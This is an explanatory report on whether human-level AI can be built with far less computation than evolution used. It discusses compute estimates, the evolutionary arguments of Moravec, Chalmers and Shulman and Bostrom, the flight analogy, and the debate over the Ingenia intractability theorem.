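# Can human-level intelligence be built for far less than it cost evolution?

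## The question, and three costs to keep apart

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human intelligence without an earlier intelligence to copy. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) reason that if a blind process could produce a human mind, engineers who are deliberately trying to build one should be able to as well, perhaps soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this the evolutionary argument and trace versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers.

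The argument doesn't settle how much time and energy it would take to build human-level intelligence. Animals have had nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and the human brain evolved very late in that history. Yet the brain runs on about 20 watts, which *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) contrasts with the heavy demands of AI. It also learns a language and much else within one childhood. Which of these would an engineer have to match: the hundreds of millions of years, the childhood or the 20 watts?

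The 20 watts is the power it takes to run a finished mind. Childhood is the time it takes to train one, and every new child has to go through it. The hundreds of millions of years are how long evolution took to find the design, a brain capable of learning so much in the first place. Much of the disagreement about how expensive human-level AI must be comes from comparing one of these costs for the machine with a different one for the human.

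### Searching for a design, and learning with it

Natural selection works wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Variants that reproduce well become common and then vary again. The effect resembles a search, although nobody compares the candidates or decides what to try next. An enormous number of designs arise, most of them fail, and the survivors are the starting points for the next round. The research group Epoch AI describes evolution as a very large search over possible neural architectures and environments that eventually produced the human brain.

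Engineers mostly search by other means. An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a picture, and passes them through simple units that multiply them by adjustable "weights" and add up the results, until it produces an answer. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes how the weights, or parameters, begin at random values and training adjusts them until the output matches the correct answer. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program then moves all the weights at once, by a small step, in the combined direction that reduces the error fastest. If w is the whole list of weights, E(w) the error and η the size of the step, each round replaces w with w − η∇E(w).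 A network with a billion weights gets a billion separate corrections from one batch of examples. An animal's life gives evolution much cruder information, a count of descendants, which doesn't show which genes were responsible.

The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how the search for a design and the learning fit together. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the program, built by the AI company DeepMind, began with random moves and no knowledge of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go beyond the rules. Within 24 hours it played each game at a superhuman level. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it needed about 44 million games of chess against itself, over about nine hours, to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program.

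Before AlphaZero played the first of those games, people had already searched for its design. They studied earlier programs, had ideas, wrote code and kept what worked, and ended up with a learning algorithm. This process of finding a learner's design is the outer search. Inner learning is the learning AlphaZero then did over its 44 million games, and its results were narrower than those of the outer search. The same design learned all three games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), but a network trained on one of them cannot play another well. DeepMind therefore had to find the design only once but train it three times. Humans are in a similar position, since natural selection supplied the genome and each child starts learning from there.

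In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with human breadth), the researcher Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the way an adult thinks to the trained program. Evolution corresponds to the engineers. He is arguing against another comparison, common in writing on AI safety, in which gradient descent corresponds to evolution and the trained network to the brain. Someone who accepts Byrnes's comparison will expect a training run to cost something like a childhood, while someone who accepts the other may expect it to cost something like the whole of evolution.

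### What each cost comes to

Comparing the three costs requires a common unit. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second, so FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures speed. The quantities are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. For example, 10^18 is three orders of magnitude above 10^15, or a thousand times as much.

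We can estimate how fast a computer would have to be, given the right software, to do what a brain does, even though brains do not literally perform floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. A graphics chip that sold for about $10,000 when he wrote could do roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. By his central guess, ten such chips, costing about $100,000, had the raw speed of a human brain in 2020. As he pointed out, that speed was not enough to match a brain, because nobody had the software and a real machine also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to it.

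Training produces the software, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a trained model. This is far more than the model needs to run once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and needed 10^19 to train, a billion times more. For recent large language models, the systems behind chatbots, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^14 for a response, a ratio of a trillion. The human counterpart to training compute is the computation a brain does while it matures. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 32 years, or a billion seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP.

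The outer search is the hardest part to estimate. For the brain, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated about 10^41 FLOP by counting the activity of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. For AI, some spending data are available. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research computing budgets that went into the final training of released models: 9.6 percent at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest, roughly three to nine times as much, paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. By the figures above, the search that produced the human brain took 10^17 times as much computation as the brain's training.

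That contrast makes the engineers look more efficient than they are. A company's computing budget leaves out decades of other people's published research and the thinking of its own staff, who do much of the searching using brains that natural selection had already produced. The budget is also measured in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle more often between experiments. Even so, no plausible correction of this kind comes near seventeen orders of magnitude, unless we count the evolution of the engineers' own brains as part of their search.

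### How the costs get mixed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought up all three costs within a few sentences on a stage in India in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reported his complaint that people compare the energy it takes to train an AI model with what a human spends on "one inference query" (inference means running a trained model). The complaint is fair, because that compares training with running. But he then counted the twenty years of food that a person eats "before you get smart", and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his conclusion that the right comparison is energy per question once the AI and the human are both trained, and that AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

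Rough arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), so a body with a 20-watt brain uses about 100 watts.

| Human side of the comparison | Energy | Grok 4's training, by comparison |
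|---|---|---|
| One brain for twenty years | 0.0035 GWh | About 90,000 times more |
| One whole body for twenty years | 0.0175 GWh | About 18,000 times more |
| 100 billion people, twenty years each | 1.75 billion GWh | Over 5 million times less |

Depending on the row, the machine takes either far more resources than its biological counterpart or far fewer. None of the rows is quite a fair comparison. A trained model can answer millions of people at once, while twenty years of upbringing produce one adult, and the last row counts only humans and omits every animal before them.

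Running costs also depend on what is counted. In 2025 Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute. But Quanta Magazine reports that concentrated mental work uses only about 5 percent more energy than rest, because most of the brain's energy goes to upkeep. If we count only that extra energy, 0.34 watt-hours is enough for about twenty minutes of human thought. A small cost per answer can also add up to a large total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and research and training took the other half.

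### Which kind of cost

"Far lower cost" could refer to energy, money, time or computation. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run used 310 GWh, cost about $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours. Energy and money are poor measures over long periods because the amount needed for the same computation changes. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and if that continued for a decade, the same calculation would need about a thirtieth of the electricity.

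Calendar time is also misleading because it leaves out how much happens in parallel. A person playing ten one-hour games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero played in nine hours. Evolution was parallel on a much larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 insects alive at once.

Computation is the main measure in the rest of this report because, unlike data and ideas, it has a standard unit. A FLOP in 2020 is the same as a FLOP in 2026. But a count of FLOP leaves out memory, the supply of training data, and the years a researcher may spend stuck on a problem.

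### What counts as human-level

This report follows Shulman and Bostrom in defining human-level intelligence as the ability to match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. They thought a machine was unlikely to be exactly equal to people in every domain unless it closely copied a brain, because software was already superhuman in many. A system will therefore meet the definition only when its weakest important ability reaches human level, and by then it will far exceed people in others.

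This makes it hard to say when somebody has built human-level intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its tests, the AIs of that year were narrower than such a person but far better at some tasks. If the standard requires parity over the whole range, those systems fail it, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and long-term memory storage was among their worst gaps. The standard can also be set at different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with samples of people on ten mental faculties, so the standard could be beating the median person on all ten or, much harder, reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

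Suppose a system can prove theorems that defeat professional mathematicians but cannot remember last week's conversation. It exceeds human ability in one area and falls short in another, and there is no common measure for weighing the two. If memory needs only a modest addition, what the developers have spent so far is close to the cost of human-level intelligence. If it needs a different design, their spending is a poor guide to that cost, because part of the outer search still lies ahead.

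### The range of possible answers

In the scenario that needs the least compute, engineers skip nearly all of evolution's search. This might be possible because good designs for a learner are simple and plentiful, or because machines can pick up much of what evolution and culture produced by training on human writing. Most of the compute would then go into a training run. A human upbringing, at 10^24 FLOP, gives some idea of how much that run would need, though artificial learners might be much less efficient than humans, or more efficient.

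Engineers may instead have to repeat part of the search, but with less computation, because they can select directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection also favoured resistance to parasites, cold and hunger. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing among these figures. Reducing 10^41 by five orders of magnitude would still leave more computation than any foreseeable computer could do, while a reduction of 25 would mean the search took less computation than the training.

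The 10^41 figure could also be too low. In the case Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that evolution reaches one on perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life. Evolution on Earth would then have been extremely lucky to find one within 10^41 FLOP, and engineers who had to search blindly, without the same luck, could use far more than that and find nothing.

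## What one natural example can prove

An existence proof is a real example showing that something is possible, however many resources it took to produce. The term comes from mathematics, where one example is enough to prove that a kind of thing exists. For example, the number 2 proves that there is an even prime number. It doesn't prove that there are others, and in fact there are none.

Human beings are an existence proof of human-level intelligence. Writers on AI have used this proof to support conclusions of very different strength: that such intelligence is physically possible, that it can run on modest hardware, that some search can find it, that a search would find it reliably, and that engineers can find it with few resources.

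Brains are made of ordinary matter and they think, so the laws of physics allow thinking. The human brain also shows that an object weighing about 1.4 kilograms and using 20 watts is enough. But the brain is living tissue, so to reach the same conclusion about computers we need a further premise, that chips can do the work of neurons with comparable resources. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s supports this premise, but the estimate rests on neuroscience, not on the fact that people exist. Some thinkers reject the premise, including the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures. Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too. If he is right, the brain's example still shows that artificial minds are possible, though perhaps not on digital computers.

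If evolution worked by ordinary physical causes, its success proves that some search can find human-level intelligence. Any supposed proof that no feasible process could produce it must therefore contain a mistake or concern something narrower. But one success doesn't show that the search would usually succeed, because anyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it succeeded, even if that took a lot of luck.

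Whether engineers can build human-level intelligence with far fewer resources than evolution used depends on the engineers, and they could succeed even if blind search almost never did. For example, no known animal communicates by radio, but people learned to do so within about a decade of first producing radio waves in a laboratory.

### Moravec's argument from birds

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) blamed the disappointing results of thirty years of AI research largely on slow computers. He thought they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. He cited evolution as evidence that the rest of the problem was manageable. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people flew, and he thought intelligent animals had likewise shown that AI was possible. In the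 1976 wording that Shulman and Bostrom quote, this gave "great confidence" that people could match the achievement "in short order". A 1978 revision says only that matching it should take about as long as other technological accomplishments.

The comparison rested on a claim about how any search for a complex design must work. Suppose a device has 30 parts, with ten candidates for each. Trying every combination would take 10^30 trials. A designer who first perfects six subassemblies of five parts each needs 10^5 trials per subassembly, or 600,000 in all, plus some planning to fit them together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but the search will finish. Moravec thought that evolution faced the same constraint and had also built in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. He concluded that if something evolved, designing an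 equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

The arithmetic works only if a designer can recognise a good subassembly before the device is finished. In evolution, each stage must have helped some creature to survive and breed, or at least not hindered it much. If human intelligence required many parts that were useless on their own, evolution could have reached it only by extraordinary luck, and its success would be poor evidence that the design problem is manageable.

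Moravec also put his claim the other way round, saying that we should not expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for our technology. The two versions are logically equivalent, so one natural thing that engineers cannot build would refute both. In 1976 there were many candidates, such as the living cell. These examples don't refute the claim if "cannot build" means "could never build", but then the claim can't be used to estimate how long the work will take.

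That spring John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded to a related paper of Moravec's in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He shared the general optimism but doubted that the main obstacle was a lack of processing power. He thought that the ideas then current in AI might fail even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both men had the same natural example, but it couldn't show whether engineers lacked hardware or ideas. McCarthy also rejected the argument that neural nets should be favoured because animals have them, writing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

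The example of human intelligence was also a poor basis for predicting when machines would match it. In the 1970s Moravec hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". A quarter of a century later, Moravec (2003) judged the best robots no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates. He calculated that robot intelligence was retracing the evolution of human intelligence about 10 million times faster, and expected it to reach human level before 2050. The evidence from evolution had hardly changed, so the new date came from what he had learned about engineering.

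### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, people will produce AI before long.

He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He listed disasters, a lack of desire to build AI, and deliberate prevention as things that might stop people. He supported the second premise with the usual argument that engineers, who work with a purpose, should in principle be much faster than blind evolution.

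Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence or some nonmechanical process, or it may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. To deal with such objections, he added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so the first is now that evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way.

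This makes the second premise easier to accept by shifting the difficulty to the first. Chalmers says that anyone who believes evolution needed extraordinary luck will now deny the first premise. It was originally as secure as anything in biology, but it now includes a claim about how lucky evolution was, which the fossil and genomic evidence for our descent doesn't establish. Chalmers thought the premise remained plausible, and claimed only a prima facie case for the conclusion.

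Chalmers was also cautious about the record of AI research. Every method had led to optimistic predictions and then disappointment, and many of the predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, and the evolutionary argument is compatible with either date.

### Two ways to fill the gap

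Chalmers's second premise goes from evolution to engineers in one step. Shulman and Bostrom broke that step down, and found two different arguments depending on whether the engineers are supposed to use evolution's own method. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
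3. If that is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will do it before long.

"Non-hard" here describes a world in which many simple designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours. In that world, most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, only one planet in 10^1000 develops it. These are extremes, and a success rate of one planet in a million would fit neither description.

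Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The claim that intelligence was non-hard is open to the objection that evolution got lucky. They have a separate worry about the third premise, which would remain even if we knew that evolution produces intelligence on every planet with life.

Evolution can make an immense number of trials, while a research team makes comparatively few and has to choose them well. Engineers may therefore be unable to solve a problem that evolution solved. We need some reason to think they can, such as their record on comparable problems or the general growth of human problem-solving, and Shulman and Bostrom insist that this evidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Without it, the argument assumes what it was meant to show, that engineers can do what evolution did.

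The opposite problem arises if we assume engineers are clever enough to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution. We could then expect them to build human-level AI whether or not it was easy to evolve, which would make the evolutionary premise redundant, or "otiose", as Shulman and Bostrom put it.

Evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve should change our estimate of engineers' chances only if we think those chances depend on that difficulty. Let p be the probability that intelligence is non-hard for evolution, a the chance that engineers succeed if it is, and b the chance that they succeed if it isn't. Their overall chance is pa + (1 − p)b. Suppose a is 90 percent and b is 20 percent. Evidence from biology that raises p from 50 to 80 percent then raises the engineers' chance from 55 to 76 percent. If a and b are equal, whether both are 90 percent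 or both are 5 percent, the same evidence leaves the engineers' chance unchanged.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms tries to do without trust in engineers' ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the better ones. The first two premises stay the same, and the rest runs:

3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to do, on a human timescale, as much selecting as natural selection did for any non-hard result.
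4. So before long people will be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence.

The doubtful premise here is that there will be enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that directly simulating the relevant evolution would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the exponential growth in chip performance. The argument therefore depends on how much of evolution's waste programmers could remove. Anyone who can't defend the computing premise has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which relies on trust in engineers. That trust may be reasonable, but the fact that people evolved doesn't justify it.

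### How good the flight analogy is

Flight is the usual example of engineers following nature's lead, and the Wright brothers did reason from flying animals. In a 1909 deposition, reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people treated human flight as the standard of impossibility. He and his brother had come to think it was possible because "thousands of the most dissimilar body structures", including insects, reptiles, birds and mammals, flew every day.

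This was better evidence than a single example, because when many unlike bodies can all do something, the ability probably doesn't depend on one peculiar design. We have only one example of human-level intelligence. Moravec's examples of octopuses, crows and elephants show that lesser kinds of intelligence evolved in very different animals, but none of these animals does everything that people do.

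People have always been able to watch birds fly, but they had no aeroplanes until 1903. Wilbur Wright said that leading scientists and inventors had tried and given up. He thought that probably ninety percent of the so-called science of flight was false.

Birds did supply some engineering ideas. In the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1900) described how a buzzard tipped over by a gust seemed to level itself by twisting its wingtips, and he planned to use the same principle in his own machine. He also took soaring birds as proof that skill mattered more than motors, and thought people had a better chance of matching birds' knowledge than nature's machinery.

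Others learned the wrong lesson from birds. In 1853, Scientific American's *Flying* proposed measuring the ratio of a bird's power to its weight, on the theory that a machine with a lower ratio must fail. Another nineteenth-century Scientific American article, *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, concluded that people would not fly until they had a material to match the goose quill, and that flying was for the time being "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable".

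Both articles treated nature's solution as a minimum requirement. In steady level flight, the power needed per unit of weight equals the speed divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, which is the lift per unit of air resistance. A slow aircraft with long, efficient wings therefore needs very little power. The Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel powered by its pilot.

The power-to-weight ratio of birds was still a useful guide to when powered flight would arrive. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* plots the same ratio for engines over time and finds that powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. It concludes that the decade of the first flight depended on engines, although insight and experiment determined who made it. On this view, computing power on the scale of the brain might matter to the timing of AI as engines did to the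 timing of flight. However, the essay describes the precedent as weak evidence and calls for a study of other cases in which people tried to design something with a biological counterpart.

Self-replication is a less encouraging case. A bacterium can copy itself in about an hour from sugar and a few simple salts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, but engineers still have no machine that can make a complete copy of itself, including its chips and motors, from raw materials. Powered flight was held up largely by one quantity, which engine builders were already improving for other reasons. A self-replicating machine has to make many different parts, and progress on one does little for the rest. In Moravec's view, AI resembles flight, and computing power plays the part that engines did. If McCarthy was right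 that the ideas were missing, flight is a less reliable precedent.

How much a natural example proves also depends on how closely the machine has to match the animal. Aeroplanes don't flap, and an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that they didn't need a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to take off from rough ground. They succeeded because people wanted only to carry loads through the air. Flapping flight has been much harder, and the essay quotes a history of the subject that describes a comprehensive theory of it as still an outstanding problem. Building human-level intelligence in the full sense is more like building a machine that can do nearly everything a bird can do in the air. A machine that did only the most useful parts of human thinking would be more like an aeroplane, so the success of aviation is more encouraging for that goal.

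### What a known cost can limit

Suppose someone has reached a goal using an amount of computation C. If others can follow the same route, they need at most C to reach it too. In this sense, the computation evolution used might set an upper limit on how much is needed to build human-level AI.

The cap depends on engineers being able to repeat evolution's route. A lottery winner may have paid two pounds for a ticket, but winning again would probably cost far more. If each independent attempt costs C and succeeds with probability q, success takes 1/q attempts on average, at an expected cost of C/q. If q is one half, the expected cost is twice that of a single attempt. If q is 1 in 10^1000, the cost of a single attempt is useless as a guide. Evolution's known cost on Earth is the cost of one successful attempt. Shulman and Bostrom's argument from computing power therefore still has to assume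 that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Otherwise, engineers might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets.

Natural selection tested animals in a physical world that already existed. Engineers repeating the process would also have to simulate a realistic world, or find a simpler test that selects for the same abilities.

A natural example sets an upper limit on the resources a task requires, but no lower limit. If nature used an amount C, the most efficient method needs no more than C and might need a trillionth as much. In aviation, human designs have been both less and more efficient than nature's. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares animals and aircraft by mass times distance travelled per unit of energy. The wandering albatross, the best animal in the comparison, scores about 2.2 kilogram-metres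 per joule. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew with a score of about 0.04, some fifty times worse. The solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S scores about 112, some fifty times better than the albatross.

These records depend heavily on which examples are compared. Before the Zephyr was added to the comparison in 2022, AI Impacts ranked the best animal ahead of the best machine by a factor of two to eight. The records also depend on the measure. Ignoring the weight carried, a monarch butterfly still goes about 200 times further than the Zephyr on the same energy.

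Engineers might even avoid the search altogether by emulating the brain. Chalmers argues separately that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. This argument uses the human brain as a blueprint as well as proof that human-level intelligence is possible. The resources required would be those needed to scan a brain and run the simulation, regardless of how long evolution took to produce the brain.

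## Whether learning human behaviour from data could be intractable

The existence of human beings doesn't rule out a proof that a particular method can't produce human intelligence. Most engineers now rely on machine learning from records of what people say and do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that this method would need an astronomical amount of time and data. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation and that some program would behave like a person, but they claim that nobody could find such a program by machine learning, except for trivially simple situations.

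### How cost can explode with size

Suppose a child has three crayons and wants to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The crudest method is to try every colouring. Ten regions allow 3^10 colourings, or 59,049, twenty allow about 3.5 billion, and fifty allow about 7 × 10^23. At one FLOP per colouring, trying them all for fifty regions would take nearly as much computation as a human upbringing. For 86 regions it would take about 10^41 FLOP, which is Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution.

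Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. Otherwise it is intractable. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as a proposed colouring of a map can. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem is tractable.

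Computer scientists usually show that a problem is NP-hard by translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into it, a technique called reduction. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, describe a parent who has to fit meetings, shopping and dental appointments into a week. There is a quick way to turn any such problem into a map whose correct colouring gives a workable schedule. If colouring maps were always easy, scheduling would be easy too. Since scheduling is NP-hard, colouring maps must be as well.

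This doesn't make every map hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a particular map may have some feature that makes it easy. For example, there are about 8 × 10^22 ways to colour the 48 adjoining US states with three colours, but Nevada and its neighbours are enough to show that every one of them gives some pair of bordering states the same colour. Nevada's five neighbours form a ring, and a ring of five needs three colours, so Nevada needs a fourth.

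### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. The examples come from a distribution D of how people might behave in each situation. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most K that behaves roughly as people do.

The formal version sets a very low standard. Let n be the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation s, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the behaviours that would be human-like in s. A program A succeeds if

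Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. Dr. Ingenia's method needs to produce such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For example, if n = 100 and one of two possible behaviours is human-like, it might be enough for one attempt in a hundred to produce a program that is right 51 percent of the time.

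Dr. Ingenia also has advantages that no real engineer has. Her data contain no errors, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable even with these advantages.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and samples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The promise is that either some efficient program no longer than k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the computer scientist Hirahara that implies this problem is intractable.

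Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the program it returned on fresh samples. If the best program after enough repetitions did clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist; if not, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible by Hirahara's result.

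### Whether the theorem is about people

AI-by-Learning began as a problem about human behaviour, but the proof draws the method's samples from whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learned human behaviour well and failed on those other distributions would produce no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". They treat this as harmless because Perfect-vs-Chance is only a tool in the proof, but the proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must handle that problem's data too.

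The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a reply published by the same journal. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) summarises the proof as showing that, under standard assumptions, some functions that are easy to sample from cannot be learned efficiently. That is a real result, but it doesn't show that human language or behaviour is among those functions.

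The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human. If we call photographs "situations" and the names of the objects in them "behaviours", the same steps lead to the conclusion that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise objects. Yet neural networks learned to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, more than a decade ago. They could do so because photographs are highly structured. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and moving a cat to the left in a photograph doesn't change the correct label.

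Human behaviour is structured too. A program that always guesses "the" as the next word of an English text is right about one time in twenty. Random guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is right one time in 50,000, if only one word counts as correct. The formal condition was meant to be far below human-likeness, but on this task it is so low that a program with no intelligence meets it. The task would be as hard as the theorem implies only if no method that runs in a reasonable time could predict the next word much better than random guessing.

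Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that the hard distributions can occur within it. Guerzhoy regards even "human-level language generation" as inherently difficult to formalise. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in preferences that let a learner generalise from limited data. A learner whose biases suit human behaviour may do well on it and fail on nearly everything else, and we can't determine from a theorem about arbitrary data whether such a learner exists.

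### What the authors can say in reply

Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem in a further article they published in 2026. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". In that statement, neither she nor Guest responds to the objection about distributions.

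One possible defence of the theorem is that engineers do badly at reproducing human behaviour in practice, whatever the proof covers. Van Rooij and colleagues report that systems often look human-like in lax tests but behave quite differently from people in stricter ones. That would be evidence against the systems even without the theorem. But they also hold that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result could count in the AI's favour.

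They also say that such systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". Their error rate could still be very low. There are about 10^30 situations that take 100 binary digits to describe, so a program that was wrong in only one in a billion of them would still be wrong in about 10^21.

They also argue that engineers can't get around the problem by splitting it up. If someone could feasibly build the parts of a mind and put them together, they reason, then building the whole would be feasible, which contradicts the theorem. This argument has the same gap as the original one, because there is a contradiction only if the whole is intractable for the behaviour people actually show.

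Rich and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, offer a more general defence. In their experience, people often expect some adjustment to the formal problem to remove the intractability, but small changes to the proof bring it back. This is a reason to distrust quick fixes, though it doesn't prove that human behaviour is hard to learn. In *Theory Before the Test* (2021), van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio draw a different lesson from intractability. They discuss an intractable model of how an animal forages among many sites, and take the intractability as a sign that the model is underconstrained. If the animal only ever has to deal with five sites, the problem becomes tractable. By that standard, the Ingenia theorem is a reason to describe the learning of human behaviour more narrowly, not to conclude that it can't be done.

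### P = NP, or a very unlikely event

Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of human beings. If a physical process on Earth produced language users, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then he says that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He finds the first option clearly easier to accept. Few computer scientists doubt that P ≠ NP, but doing so is respectable because the claim is unproven, whereas the second option requires an almost impossible piece of luck.

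Arguments like the Ingenia theorem assume that P ≠ NP, so they no longer hold if P = NP. Human-level AI might still take a huge amount of compute in that case, because an algorithm can be efficient in the technical sense and take n^100 steps. The existence of people is only weak evidence for P = NP, which is a claim about problems of every size, whereas the human species is one result of limited size. Similarly, colouring one map of fifty regions doesn't show that all maps are easy to colour.

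Our existence can't rule out luck. But luck on that scale could explain only how the human design arose, not why children learn to talk. Well over 100 million babies are born every year, and nearly all of them come to behave like the people around them after seeing a limited sample of what those people do. A child's learning is much closer to Dr. Ingenia's task than anything evolution did, and it takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP.

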